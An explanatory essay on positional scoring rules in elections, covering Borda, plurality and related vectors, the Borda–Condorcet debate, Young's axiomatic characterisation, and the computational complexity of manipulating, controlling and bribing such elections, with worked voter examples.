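# Positional scoring rules in elections, and how the number of distinct scores affects manipulation and control

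## What a scoring rule is, and what counts as a distinct value

Under a positional scoring rule, each voter ranks the candidates from best to worst, each position in the ranking is worth a set number of points, and the candidate with the most points wins. Plurality voting is one such rule, with one point for first place and none for any other. The Borda count is another, and gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on a ballot. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) describes several positional scoring rules in use. Nauru uses one to elect its parliament, Slovenia uses one to elect the two deputies of its Italian and Hungarian minorities, and American baseball uses one to choose its Most Valuable Player.

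Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a common decision, has long compared positional scoring rules for fairness. Computer scientists later asked how much computation it takes to find out whether lying voters, an organiser who adds or removes voters, or an outsider who buys ballots can change the winner. The answer varies a great deal with the list of points a rule assigns, and much of the variation has to do with how many different numbers the list contains. Plurality uses two values, 1 and 0, while the Borda count uses as many as there are candidates.

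### Ballots, vectors and winners

In an election with m candidates, each ballot ranks all of them without ties. A scoring vector is a list of numbers (s1, s2, ..., sm) that never increases from left to right, and a candidate in i-th place on a ballot earns si points from it. The candidates with the highest total over all ballots win, and a tie for first place counts as winning unless stated otherwise. If all the entries are equal, every candidate ties in every election, so most authors also require s1 to be larger than sm.

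| Rule | Vector for m candidates | Vector for 4 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, ..., 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Veto | (1, ..., 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| k-approval | k ones, then zeros | (1, 1, 0, 0) for k = 2 |
| Borda | (m−1, m−2, ..., 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1, 0) |
| Dowdall | (1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/m) | (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4) |

Plurality is 1-approval. Veto, sometimes called antiplurality, generalises to k-veto, which gives a point for every place except the last k. Nauru uses the Dowdall rule.

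In an example election, eleven voters rank candidates a, b and c. Two rank a > b > c, three rank a > c > b, four rank b > c > a, and two rank c > b > a. Candidate a has five first places and six last places. Candidate b has four first places, four second places and three last places, and c has two first, seven second and two last.

| Rule | Vector | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 4 | 2 | a |
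| Dowdall | (1, 1/2, 1/3) | 7 | 7 | 6 1/6 | a and b tie |
| Borda | (2, 1, 0) | 10 | 12 | 11 | b |
| Veto | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 8 | 9 | c |

The same ballots can elect any of the three candidates, depending only on how much a second place is worth. If the scoring vector is (1, s, 0), with s between 0 and 1, then a has 5 points, b has 4 + 4s and c has 2 + 7s. So a wins when s is below 1/4, b wins when s is between 1/4 and 2/3, and c wins when s is above 2/3, with ties at 1/4 and 2/3. The example is small and somewhat contrived, but Llamazares (2026) notes in *A general model for dealing with ranking voting systems* that the choice of vector may significantly influence results, including in sports competitions.

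Six of the eleven voters prefer b to a, and six prefer b to c. So b beats each rival head-to-head, which makes it a Condorcet winner. Plurality elects a, even though a loses to both other candidates 5 to 6 and is therefore a Condorcet loser.

In practice, voters often rank only some of the candidates. Fox and Bruyns compare three ways of scoring a ballot that ranks three candidates out of five. An "untreated" Borda count gives the ranked candidates 5, 4 and 3 points and the other two nothing. A "modified" count gives 3, 2 and 1. An "averaged" count gives 5, 4 and 3, plus 1.5 to each unranked candidate, so that partial and full ballots both total 15 points. In all three systems, a short ballot follows a different vector from a long one. The theory of scoring rules mostly assumes complete rankings.

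### When two vectors are the same rule

Add the same constant d to every entry of a vector. Each ballot now gives every candidate d extra points, so with n voters every total rises by nd and the gaps between candidates stay where they were. Multiply every entry by the same positive number and all the gaps stretch or shrink in proportion, but none of them changes sign. Neither operation can alter a result. (Both arguments need complete ballots. If unranked candidates get a flat zero, a constant added to the ranked places does widen the gap between the two groups.)

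This is why the Borda rule can be written in so many ways. For three candidates, Fox and Bruyns use (3, 2, 1), most computer scientists use (2, 1, 0), and *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) scales every vector to run from 1 to 0, which gives (1, 1/2, 0). Subtracting 1/3 from each entry of Dowdall's vector (1, 1/2, 1/3) and multiplying the result by 3/2 gives (1, 1/4, 0), the point on the scale where a and b tie. With three candidates, Dowdall is therefore halfway between plurality and Borda.

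The converse also holds. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2014), in *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules*, normalise a vector of whole numbers by subtracting its last entry from every entry and then dividing by the greatest common divisor of the results. A vector with fractions is first multiplied by a common denominator. Two vectors have the same winners in every election exactly when they have the same normalised form. To show that vectors with different normalised forms sometimes give different winners, they scale the two normalised vectors until the first entries agree, find the first place where the vectors differ, and build a set of ballots in which two candidates are far ahead of the rest and that place decides between them. The ballots of the eleven voters are a smaller example, since the result under any vector (1, s, 0) with s below 1/4 differs from the result under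 any with s between 1/4 and 2/3.

Adding a constant to every entry of a scoring vector, or multiplying every entry by a positive number, never changes which entries are equal. The number of distinct values ("coefficients" in the research papers) therefore stays the same.

### Taking a vector apart

Every scoring vector is a sum of k-approval vectors, up to a constant. Take (4, 2, 1, 0). It drops by 2 after the first place, by 1 after the second and by 1 after the third, and

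(4, 2, 1, 0) = 2·(1, 0, 0, 0) + 1·(1, 1, 0, 0) + 1·(1, 1, 1, 0).

Each drop contributes one k-approval vector, and the size of the drop is its weight. Llamazares and Peña, in *Scoring rules and social choice properties*, derive the general formula from a candidate's "cumulative standings". Let Ak be the number of voters who place the candidate among their top k, which is simply its k-approval score. The number of voters who place it exactly k-th is Ak minus the count for the top k−1. Put that into the ordinary sum of points, collect the terms that contain each Ak, and the candidate's total becomes

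(s1 − s2)·A1 + (s2 − s3)·A2 + ... + (s(m−1) − sm)·A(m−1) + sm·n.

The last term is the same for everyone, because all n voters place every candidate somewhere in the top m. It can be dropped.

In the eleven-voter election, Borda's scores (2, 1, 0) are the sum of plurality's (1, 0, 0) and veto's (1, 1, 0), so each candidate's Borda total is the sum of their plurality and veto totals: 5 + 5 = 10 for a, 4 + 8 = 12 for b, and 2 + 9 = 11 for c. Candidate b wins under Borda despite coming second under both plurality and veto. If a candidate wins under every k-approval rule, no weighting of those rules can put a rival ahead. Llamazares and Peña point out in *Positional voting systems generated by cumulative standings functions* that a candidate wins under every scoring rule if and only if they win under every k-approval rule. No candidate does so here, because a wins under plurality and c wins under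 veto.

A drop of zero between adjacent entries contributes no term, so the number of terms is the number of places where the vector decreases, which is the number of distinct values minus one. A k-approval rule needs one term. The vector (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) needs two, plurality plus veto, regardless of the number of candidates. Subtracting one from each entry gives (1, 0, ..., 0, −1), which is one point for the favourite and minus one for the least liked. Borda needs m−1 terms, all of weight one.

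The distinct values also determine how much of a voter's ranking affects the scores. With ten candidates, a voter under 2-approval only chooses which two candidates get a point, and there are 45 ways to do so. Under (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), a voter only chooses a first and a last candidate, and there are 90 ways to do so. Under Borda, each of the 3,628,800 possible rankings assigns points differently.

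### One vector for every number of candidates

A scoring vector of length three applies only to elections with three candidates. If c withdraws from the example, the remaining contest needs a vector of length two. With two candidates every scoring rule is equivalent to plurality, so b beats a by 6 to 5. If a candidate joins instead, (2, 1, 0) could be extended to (3, 2, 1, 0), (2, 1, 1, 0) or another vector of length four. A scoring rule therefore has to fix one vector for each number of candidates.

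The vectors for different numbers of candidates need not resemble one another. *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (2017) gives the example of a rule that uses Borda when the number of candidates is even and plurality when it is odd. Theorems about all scoring rules would be messy if they had to cover such hybrids. *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections*, by Betzler and Dorn, introduces the usual remedy, which is to consider only pure scoring rules. In a pure rule, the vector for m+1 candidates is the vector for m candidates with one entry inserted where it keeps the list from increasing. Borda is pure, since (3, 2, 1, 0) is (2, 1, 0) with a 3 in front. So are k-approval, where one inserts a zero, k-veto, where one inserts a one, and Dowdall, where one adds 1/(m+1) at the end. The even-odd hybrid is not pure, because deleting an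 entry from (3, 2, 1, 0) never gives (1, 0, 0) or an equivalent vector.

Unlike the number of distinct values, purity depends on how a rule's scores are written. If Borda is scaled to run from 1 to 0, its vectors for three and four candidates are (1, 1/2, 0) and (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0), and deleting one score from the longer vector never gives the shorter one. Hemaspaandra and colleagues fix this with a looser condition, which requires only that the deletion leave an equivalent vector.

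Kenig (2018), in *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences*, defines a rule as K-valued if, from some number of candidates onwards, every one of its vectors contains exactly K distinct values. Plurality, veto and k-approval are 2-valued. So is a rule under which each voter approves half the candidates, even though k grows with the number of candidates. The rule (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) is 3-valued. Baseball's award voters rank ten players for 14, 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 1 point, which makes an 11-valued rule if everyone else gets zero. Formula 1's scale since 2010, which Betzler and Dorn quote as 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1 and then zeros, also has eleven values. Borda and Dowdall are not K-valued for any K, because each new candidate adds a new value.

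The qualification "from some number of candidates onwards" matters because different rules can share a vector when there are few candidates. With three candidates, Borda and the 3-valued rule (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) both use (2, 1, 0), so they are identical. With four, Borda uses (3, 2, 1, 0) and the other rule uses (2, 1, 1, 0). A single vector is therefore not enough to tell whether a rule has few or many distinct values, since that depends on how the vector changes as candidates are added.

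Betzler and Dorn observe that as the vectors lengthen, either the number of different values or the number of places sharing a single value grows without limit. If only K values are available for m places, at least one value must fill m/K places or more. Both numbers can grow together, as in a rule that gives descending points to the top half of the ballot and zero to everybody in the bottom half. Proofs about all pure rules at once tend to begin by splitting into these two cases.

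### Changing the winner as a computing problem

Different people can interfere with an election in different ways, and each way can be stated precisely as a yes-or-no question. In every version, someone wants a particular candidate, p, to win and knows how everyone else votes or would vote, though real schemers seldom know that much.

The *manipulation* problem is to decide, given the sincere voters' ballots, a number of manipulators and a candidate p, whether the manipulators can fill in their ballots so that p wins. They may cast any ballots, regardless of their true preferences. Manipulation by several voters acting together is called coalitional.

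Suppose two manipulators replace the two c > b > a voters in the example, and let p be c. Under the Borda rule, the nine sincere ballots give a and b 10 points each and c only 7. Both manipulators put c first, which raises c to 11, and each must also give one point to their second choice. If both give it to b, as they would under sincere voting, b reaches 12 and c loses. If one gives it to a and the other to b, all three candidates finish on 11 and c is among the winners. Most of the difficulty of manipulation lies in this last step, where the manipulators must distribute points they would rather not give to anyone. Under k-approval, each unwanted approval is worth one point, while a Borda ballot requires the manipulator to assign one score of each value from m−2 down to 0.

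In *control* problems, an organiser changes who takes part in the election, and the question is whether this can make p win. In control by adding voters, the organiser may admit at most k voters from a list of unregistered voters with known rankings. In control by deleting voters, the organiser may remove at most k voters. Under Borda, deleting a single b > c > a ballot from the eleven leaves every candidate on 10 points, and this tie is enough for c or a to count as a winner. In control by adding or deleting candidates, the ballots stay the same and the set of candidates changes. Plurality, for instance, elects a unless c is removed.

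*Bribery* is the problem of deciding, given all the ballots, a number k and a candidate p, whether an outsider can make p win by rewriting at most k ballots. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) introduced this problem, along with a version in which each voter has a price and the briber has a budget. If the outsider changes one b > c > a ballot in the example to c > a > b, Borda gives c 12 points, a 11 and b 10. *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2018) describes bribery as a deletion of voters followed by a manipulation.

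Such a problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Manipulating a plurality election is in P because every manipulator can simply vote for p, and one count shows whether that is enough for p to win. A problem is in the class NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take far longer. Manipulation, control and bribery are all in NP for the rules above, since checking a proposed set of ballots or deletions only requires adding up points.

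The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that every other problem in NP reduces to them. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast way to turn each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast method for B would give a fast method for A. To show that B is hard, one reduces a known NP-complete problem to it. If any NP-complete problem were in P, all of NP would be too, which few researchers expect. This kind of hardness concerns the worst instances, however, and many individual elections may still be easy to rig.

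The nine sincere voters are enough to illustrate a reduction if voters can have weights. A voter of weight w counts as w voters who must all cast the same ballot. Two separate manipulators could keep c from losing by ranking different rivals second, but one manipulator of weight 2 cannot, because both second-place points go to the same rival, who then finishes with 12 points to c's 11.

The partition problem, which is NP-complete, is to decide whether a list of whole numbers with sum 2W can be divided into two groups that each add up to W. Give each of the nine sincere voters weight W, so that a and b have 10W points each and c has 7W. Then add one manipulator for each number on the list, with that number as weight. Even if all the manipulators put c first, c reaches only 11W, a third of all the points in the election. So c can win only in a three-way tie, which requires the manipulators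 to divide their second places so that a and b each get weight W. A fast algorithm for manipulating weighted Borda elections with only three candidates would therefore also solve the partition problem.

Replacing each voter of weight w with w ordinary voters does not carry the hardness over to unweighted elections, because the new election would be enormous compared with the puzzle. A weight of a million takes seven digits to write down, but a million separate ballots take a million lines. With three candidates, the unweighted problem is easy. Only six rankings exist, and all that matters is how many manipulators choose each. Ten manipulators have 3,003 combinations to try, and the number grows with roughly the fifth power of the size of the group, which is polynomial. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor conclude that the unweighted problem can be hard only when the number of candidates is unbounded.

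## From Borda's proposal to Young's theorem, 1770 to 1975

People argued about which scoring vector to use, and whether to use one at all, long before anyone asked how hard a scoring rule is to rig. The philosopher and later cardinal Nicholas of Cusa described the Borda rule in 1433 and unsuccessfully proposed it for electing the Holy Roman Emperor. The modern argument began in Paris about 350 years later, between Jean-Charles de Borda, a naval officer and mathematician, and the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and political reformer.

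### Borda's count and Condorcet's objection

Borda and Condorcet both belonged to the French Academy of Sciences, whose members voted on a ranked list of new candidates and sent it to the King. Borda claimed to have put his ideas forward as early as 1770, but his memoir on elections dates from 1784. Barnett (2021) recounts in *The French Connection* that Condorcet, as the Academy's permanent secretary, arranged for the memoir to appear in the proceedings for 1781, which were then in preparation.

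Borda's example has 21 voters. One ranks A > B > C, seven rank A > C > B, seven rank B > C > A, and six rank C > B > A. Plurality elects A with eight first places, although the other thirteen voters put A last. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, quote Borda's comparison of B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a third, weaker than either. Borda proposed instead to give 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. A then gets 37 points, B gets 42 and C wins with 47. He made the steps equal because a ballot A > B > C gives no reason to think that the voter puts B closer to A than to C.

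The same totals can be computed from head-to-head contests. If the points are lowered to 2, 1 and 0, a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks below it, so its total is the sum of its votes against each rival. C gets 13 votes against A and 13 against B, for a total of 26, which is its original 47 minus one point per voter. Condorcet also looked at head-to-head contests, but he counted how many each candidate wins and ignored the margins, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

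The two approaches can disagree even in tiny elections. Feld and Grofman, in *Borda count in n dimensional issue space*, give a case with five voters, three of whom rank x > y > z and two y > z > x. A majority puts x first, yet Borda elects y by 7 points to 6. One might blame the Borda vector for this, since any vector (1, s, 0) with s below 1/3 elects x, including Dowdall's. Condorcet had an example that no choice of vector can repair:

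| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A > B > C |
| 1 | A > C > B |
| 29 | B > A > C |
| 10 | B > C > A |
| 10 | C > A > B |
| 1 | C > B > A |

A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and beats C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But A has 31 first places and 39 second places, while B has 39 first places and 31 second places. Each is last on 11 ballots. Under any scoring vector, B's total minus A's total is therefore

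(39 − 31)·s1 + (31 − 39)·s2 = 8·(s1 − s2).

No scoring rule elects A alone, because B finishes ahead of A whenever a first place is worth more than a second, and A and B tie if the two places are worth the same.

Condorcet concluded that a points system was "bound to lead to error" because it relied on irrelevant factors. The irrelevant factor here is C, whom 59 of the 81 voters rank last. Ten voters rank B first, C second and A last, and under Borda each of them gives B a two-point lead over A. Only one voter ranks A first, C second and B last. The ten ballots more than make up for A's majority over B, so the voters' views of C decide the contest between A and B. Condorcet's complaint was about sincere ballots. Borda answered a separate worry about insincere ballots by saying that his scheme was meant only for honest men.

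### The axioms that leave only scoring rules

Nearly two centuries later, two mathematicians independently identified the conditions that characterize scoring rules. Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a method of ranking the candidates to be a "point system". In 1975, Peyton Young proved the corresponding theorem for methods of choosing winners, using four axioms.

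- *Anonymity*: if voters swap ballots with one another, the winners stay the same.
- *Neutrality*: if the candidates swap names on every ballot, the winners swap names in the same way.
- *Consistency*: if two separate groups of voters have some winners in common, then the winners of the merged electorate are exactly those common winners.
- *Continuity*: if one group elects only a, and a second group elects anyone at all, then enough copies of the first group merged with the second still elect only a.

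A voting rule satisfies all four if and only if it is a scoring rule. (The axioms also let in vectors that nobody would use, such as (0, 0, 1), which rewards last places. Smith shows that the points come in the natural order exactly when the method is also monotonic, meaning roughly that moving up on a ballot never hurts a candidate.)

Scoring rules satisfy the axioms. Scores add when electorates merge, so a candidate who leads in both groups leads in the union, ahead of any candidate who trails in either group. A lead also grows with the number of copies of an electorate, which gives continuity.

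The converse is harder to prove. With three candidates, Young's argument runs roughly as follows. By anonymity, only the number of voters with each of the six possible rankings matters. A group of six voters, one per ranking, stays the same when the candidates' names are swapped, so by neutrality all three candidates win in it. By consistency, adding this group to any election leaves the winners unchanged. Winners can therefore be defined even for negative numbers of voters, by adding such groups until every count is positive. Elections then correspond to all points with integer coordinates in six-dimensional space.

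The elections in which A is among the winners form a region of this space. By consistency, merging two elections in the region gives another election in it, so the region is convex. The same holds for B. Unless the rule always elects everybody, continuity ensures that the two regions overlap only along their boundary, so a flat surface through the origin separates them. Such a surface corresponds to a weighted sum, so each ballot adds a fixed amount to A's lead over B. By neutrality, this amount, w(i, j), depends only on the places i and j that A and B occupy on the ballot.

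The last step is to show that w(i, j) is a difference between two scores. Take the three ballots A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three ballots again, so the candidates must tie and A's lead over B must be zero:

w(1, 2) + w(3, 1) + w(2, 3) = 0.

Swapping two candidates reverses the lead, so w(3, 1) = −w(1, 3). Also, w(1, 3) = w(1, 2) + w(2, 3). Let s3 = 0, s2 = w(2, 3) and s1 = w(1, 3). Then every w(i, j) equals si − sj, so the rule is the scoring rule with vector (s1, s2, s3).

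Without continuity, a few more rules qualify, which Smith calls generalised point systems. One is plurality with ties broken by the Borda count. Suppose half of a group votes a > b > c and the other half b > c > a. Plurality ties a with b, and the Borda count then elects b. If one more voter ranks a first, a wins, even if the group had a million members. Continuity excludes rules that let one ballot override a group of any size.

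Nothing in the axioms bears on how many distinct values the vector contains, so plurality passes as readily as Borda.

### The 81 voters again

Young's theorem relies most on the consistency axiom. Condorcet's example shows that a rule satisfying this axiom can reject a candidate who beats every other candidate in pairwise majority votes. The 81 voters in the example fall into three groups. The first contains ten voters each for A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. The second contains one each for A > C > B, C > B > A and B > A > C. The third contains 20 voters for A > B > C and 28 for B > A > C.

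By the symmetry argument above, any anonymous and neutral rule elects all three candidates in each of the first two groups. In the last group B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 28 votes to 20 and C unanimously. If the rule always elects Condorcet winners, it elects B there, and if it is also consistent, it must elect B in the whole electorate. But A is the Condorcet winner of the whole electorate, so no anonymous, neutral and consistent rule can always elect the Condorcet winner.

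One side takes this as an argument for B. The mathematician Donald Saari reasons that the first two groups treat the candidates alike, so they should cancel out, and most of the remaining voters prefer B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him and the philosopher Michael Dummett among the defenders of the Borda winner. The other side, where it lists Mathias Risse and Steven Brams, can reply that 20 of the 30 voters in the first group prefer A to B, and that cancelling the group out throws away those preferences.

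Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, show that consistency and Condorcet's principle are compatible if a group chooses whole rankings of the candidates instead of winners. Kemeny's rule is the only method that satisfies both, along with neutrality and the Pareto property (a candidate whom everyone prefers to another ranks above it). It selects the ranking that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairs, counted over all voters.

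For the 30 voters in the first group, Kemeny's rule gives a three-way tie between A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, with 40 disagreements each. For the 48 voters in the last group, it chooses B > A > C. The two results have no ranking in common, so consistency does not restrict the result when the groups are combined. Kemeny's rule can therefore choose A > B > C for the whole electorate, with 73 disagreements against 74 for B > A > C. I doubt this refutes the Borda side, since it requires consistency of rankings instead of winners, but it does show that a Condorcet supporter need not give up consistency altogether.

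A second compromise applies Borda scores repeatedly. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) studies rules that remove low-scoring candidates, recompute the Borda totals without them and repeat. Baldwin's rule removes the lowest scorer each time, and Nanson's removes everyone at or below the average. A Condorcet winner always scores above the average, for reasons given below, so neither rule can remove one. In Condorcet's example the Borda totals are 101 for A, 109 for B and 33 for C. Both rules remove C, and A then beats B by 41 to 40. Smith had already shown in 1973 that among elimination rules based on scoring, only those using Borda scores always elect the Condorcet winner. Goto and Nakada prove that no recursive Borda rule is fully consistent, so this compromise also gives up consistency. Marquette, Michigan, used a rule of this kind but repealed it in 1933 because the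 count was so complicated.

### Why Borda never elects a Condorcet loser

Someone who accepts consistency, and with it scoring rules, must still choose a scoring vector. Young had characterised the Borda rule in 1974 using neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and cancellation. *Faithfulness* means that if there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins. *Cancellation* means that if every head-to-head contest is a tie, all the candidates win.

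Cancellation, which requires all candidates to tie whenever every pair is tied, singles out Borda's rule. With the two ballots a > b > c and c > b > a, every pair is tied one vote to one, so all three candidates must tie. But a and c each get s1 + s3 points and b gets 2·s2, so s2 must be halfway between s1 and s3. With four candidates, the ballots abcd, cbad, dcab and dbac also tie every pair. Candidate a gets s1 + 3·s3 from them, b gets 3·s2 + s4, and d gets 2·s1 + 2·s4. If s4 is 0, these totals are equal only if s2 is two thirds of s1 and s3 is one third of s1, which is Borda's rule.

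The link between Borda totals and head-to-head contests also explains why a Condorcet loser never wins under Borda. A candidate's margin against a rival is its votes in their head-to-head contest minus the rival's. Goto and Nakada write the Borda score, shifted so that the average is zero, as the sum of a candidate's margins. A Condorcet loser has only negative margins, so its score is below average. A Condorcet winner has only positive margins, so its score is above average. It may still lose, as A does with the 81 voters, but it never comes last. Smith found that Borda is the only scoring rule that guarantees this.

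Other vectors can elect a Condorcet loser, because a candidate can lose every pairwise contest narrowly while collecting the places that the vector overvalues. For a vector (1, s, 0) with s above 1/2, Doi and Nakamura's construction takes L voters with y > x > z, another L with z > x > y, and a smaller number L' with y > z > x. Then x loses to both rivals by L votes to L + L'. It is second on 2L ballots and has 2Ls points, against L + L' for y and less for z, so x wins if L' is smaller than (2s − 1)·L. With s = 0.6, six voters in each large group and one extra are enough: x gets 7.2 points, y gets 7 and z gets 6.6. If s is below 1/2, one instead puts x first on nearly half the ballots and last on the others. Fishburn and Gehrlein showed in 1976 that, with three or more candidates, Borda is the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser.

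Doi and Nakamura reproduce a calculation by Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes of how often a rule elects the Condorcet loser when there is one, for three candidates and 101 voters. The probability is 4.7% for plurality, 1.3% at s = 0.2, 0.1% at s = 0.4 and zero for Borda, then rises to 4.5% for veto. These figures depend on assumptions about how voters' rankings are distributed, but the problem is fairly rare even for plurality and almost disappears for vectors near Borda's.

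Doi and Nakamura proved in 2026 that a vector closer to Borda's is not necessarily safer when rules are compared election by election. They say that one rule *dominates* another if it elects a Condorcet loser in only some of the elections where the other does, and in no others. Borda dominates every other scoring rule, but no other scoring rule dominates any.

An election with 45 voters illustrates this. Nine rank x > y > z, four x > z > y, nine y > x > z, nine z > x > y, and fourteen z > y > x. Candidate x loses to each rival by 22 votes to 23. Under (4, 3, 0), the vector halfway between Borda and veto, x gets 106 points, y gets 105 and z gets 104, so the Condorcet loser wins. Under veto, which is further from Borda, y wins with 32 points to x's 31. Doi and Nakamura construct such elections for every pair of non-Borda vectors with three candidates. They extend them to longer vectors by inserting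 candidates and adding symmetric groups of voters who favor none of the original three. The result shows that such elections are possible, not how often they occur, so it is compatible with the probabilities above. Someone who cares about how often a rule fails still has reason to prefer a vector near Borda's.

### Independence and distance

Condorcet's complaint about irrelevant factors has a modern counterpart in the economist Kenneth Arrow's condition of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that society's ranking of x and y depend only on how each voter ranks x against y. Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more candidates, no method of ranking them for all possible ballots satisfies this condition and the Pareto property without making one voter a dictator. Maskin (2025), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, argues that the condition is stricter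 than it needs to be to prevent spoilers. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump > Kasich > Rubio, 25% Rubio > Kasich > Trump and 35% Kasich > Trump > Rubio. Plurality elects Trump, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% moved Rubio from first place to last, Kasich would win.

Maskin's weaker condition lets the social ranking of x and y also depend on how many candidates each voter places between them. Plurality still fails, since the middle group has nobody between Kasich and Trump before or after the change. Borda passes, because a ballot's contribution to the gap between x and y is one point plus one for each candidate in between. No other scoring rule passes. Moving a neighbouring pair x, y from the top two places on a ballot to second and third changes x's lead over y from s1 − s2 to s2 − s3. The condition requires that such moves, anywhere on the ballot, never affect the social ranking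 of x and y, so the steps between consecutive scores must all be equal.

Maskin's theorem is strong because it does not assume a scoring rule. Besides anonymity, neutrality and a form of continuity, it uses positive responsiveness (roughly, a candidate who rises on some ballots must not fall in the result, and any tie breaks in its favour) and a much weaker version of Young's consistency. The weak version applies only when all the groups produce the same complete ranking without ties, and even instant-runoff voting satisfies it. The Borda count is the only method of ranking the candidates that meets all these conditions. Maskin's proof relies on a continuum of voters, but Barokas and Nitzan extended the result to finite electorates in the same year.

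Whether this answers Condorcet depends on how one interprets a middle ranking. Suppose 45% of voters rank x > z > y and 55% rank y > x > z. Borda elects x. If the 45% move z to the bottom, Borda elects y, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Maskin considers this a virtue, because to an observer who knows nothing else about the candidates, a voter's placing z between x and y is evidence that the voter sees a larger gap between them. It seems to me that this evidence is weakest in politics, where voters and parties often know who the candidates are and can choose who ends up in the middle. On Condorcet's view, z is still irrelevant, since 55% of voters prefer y to x in both cases.

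Fujishige and Nakada (2026), in *Scoring Rules as Least-Squares Estimators*, try to explain what a points total measures. They treat each ballot as a point in space, with one coordinate per candidate. Under Borda, the ballot A > B > C is the point (2, 1, 0) and C > B > A is (0, 1, 2). The point that best represents the electorate can be defined as the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the ballots. This point is the average of the ballots, because for n ballots with average p, the sum for any point x is n times the squared distance from x to p, plus a constant. Each candidate's coordinate in the average is their total score divided by n. In Borda's example with 21 voters, the best point is (16/21, 1, 26/21), and C has the largest coordinate.

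This holds for every scoring vector, so it gives no reason to favour Borda. The vector determines how far apart the ballots lie. If a voter swaps the candidates in two neighbouring places, the distance between the old and new ballots is √2 times the drop in score between those places. Every such swap therefore moves a Borda ballot equally far, while a k-approval ballot moves only if the swap is between places k and k+1.

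## One voter who lies, 1973 to 1989

Borda meant his count only for honest men, and an example with one dishonest voter shows why. Under the Borda rule, the eleven voters in the running example give 10 points to a, 12 to b and 11 to c. Suppose a twelfth voter prefers c to b and b to a. The honest ballot c > b > a ties b and c at 13 points, with a at 10. If the voter submits c > a > b instead, c still reaches 13, but b stays at 12 and a gets 11, so c wins alone.

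Under plurality, the same voter would need a different lie. An honest vote leaves a, the voter's last choice, with 5 votes, b with 4 and c with 3. Voting for b instead creates a tie between a and b.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that every reasonable voting rule has elections in which a voter can gain by misreporting their ranking. Allan Gibbard proved a precise version in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. The theorem covers rules that don't use chance, accept any ranking from any voter and always name exactly one winner. If at least three candidates can win under such a rule, then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or some voter can get a better result in some election by misreporting their ranking.

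Both proofs used Arrow's theorem. They start with a rule under which nobody can ever gain by lying. To compare x with y, one moves both to the top of every ballot, in the order each voter prefers, and sees which one the rule elects. Because nobody can gain by lying, these comparisons form a ranking that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so by Arrow's theorem there is a dictator.

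Scoring rules can produce ties, so the theorem applies only when a fixed order of the candidates breaks them. With two or more voters there is no dictator, since the count does not depend on who cast which ballot. Some candidates may be unable to win. Under veto with two voters and five candidates, for instance, the voters can veto at most two candidates, so the winner is always among the first three in the tie-breaking order. But the theorem requires only three possible winners, and every scoring rule with at least two voters and at least three candidates has them.

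Suppose a voter truly ranks x first and y second among three or more candidates. The voter can bury y by moving it to last place, which widens x's lead over y by s2 − sm. The voter can also desert x by swapping x and y, which improves y's position against everyone except x by s1 − s2. These two gains add up to s1 − sm, which is positive for every scoring vector, so no choice of scores can make both lies useless. Only deserting can help under plurality, and only burying can help under veto. Under Borda with three candidates, each lie gains one point. If s1 and sm stay fixed, lowering s2 reduces the gain from burying but increases the gain from deserting.

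### An algorithm that finds the lie

That a profitable lie exists somewhere does not mean that a voter can find it. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that a rule might be safe in practice if working out how to lie took too long. For scoring rules this hope fails at once. Their algorithm assumes that the manipulator knows all the other ballots and wants p to win:

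1. Put p first. This fixes p's final total, T.
2. Go to the next place on the ballot, worth si points. Look for an unplaced candidate whose total from the other ballots, plus si, is at most T. If there are several, any of them will do.
3. If there is none, stop and report that p cannot win. Otherwise place the candidate and repeat step 2 until the ballot is full.

Suppose the twelfth voter wants a to win under Borda. First place brings a to 12 points. Second place would bring b to 13, which is too many, but c only to 12, so the algorithm puts c second and b last. The ballot a > c > b leaves all three candidates tied on 12, so a is among the winners. If the voter wants c to win, the algorithm may return the honest ballot, because a tie counts as winning. If the voter wants c to win alone, "at most T" in step 2 is replaced with "less than T". The algorithm then can't put b second, because b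 would tie with c on 13, so it returns the lie c > a > b.

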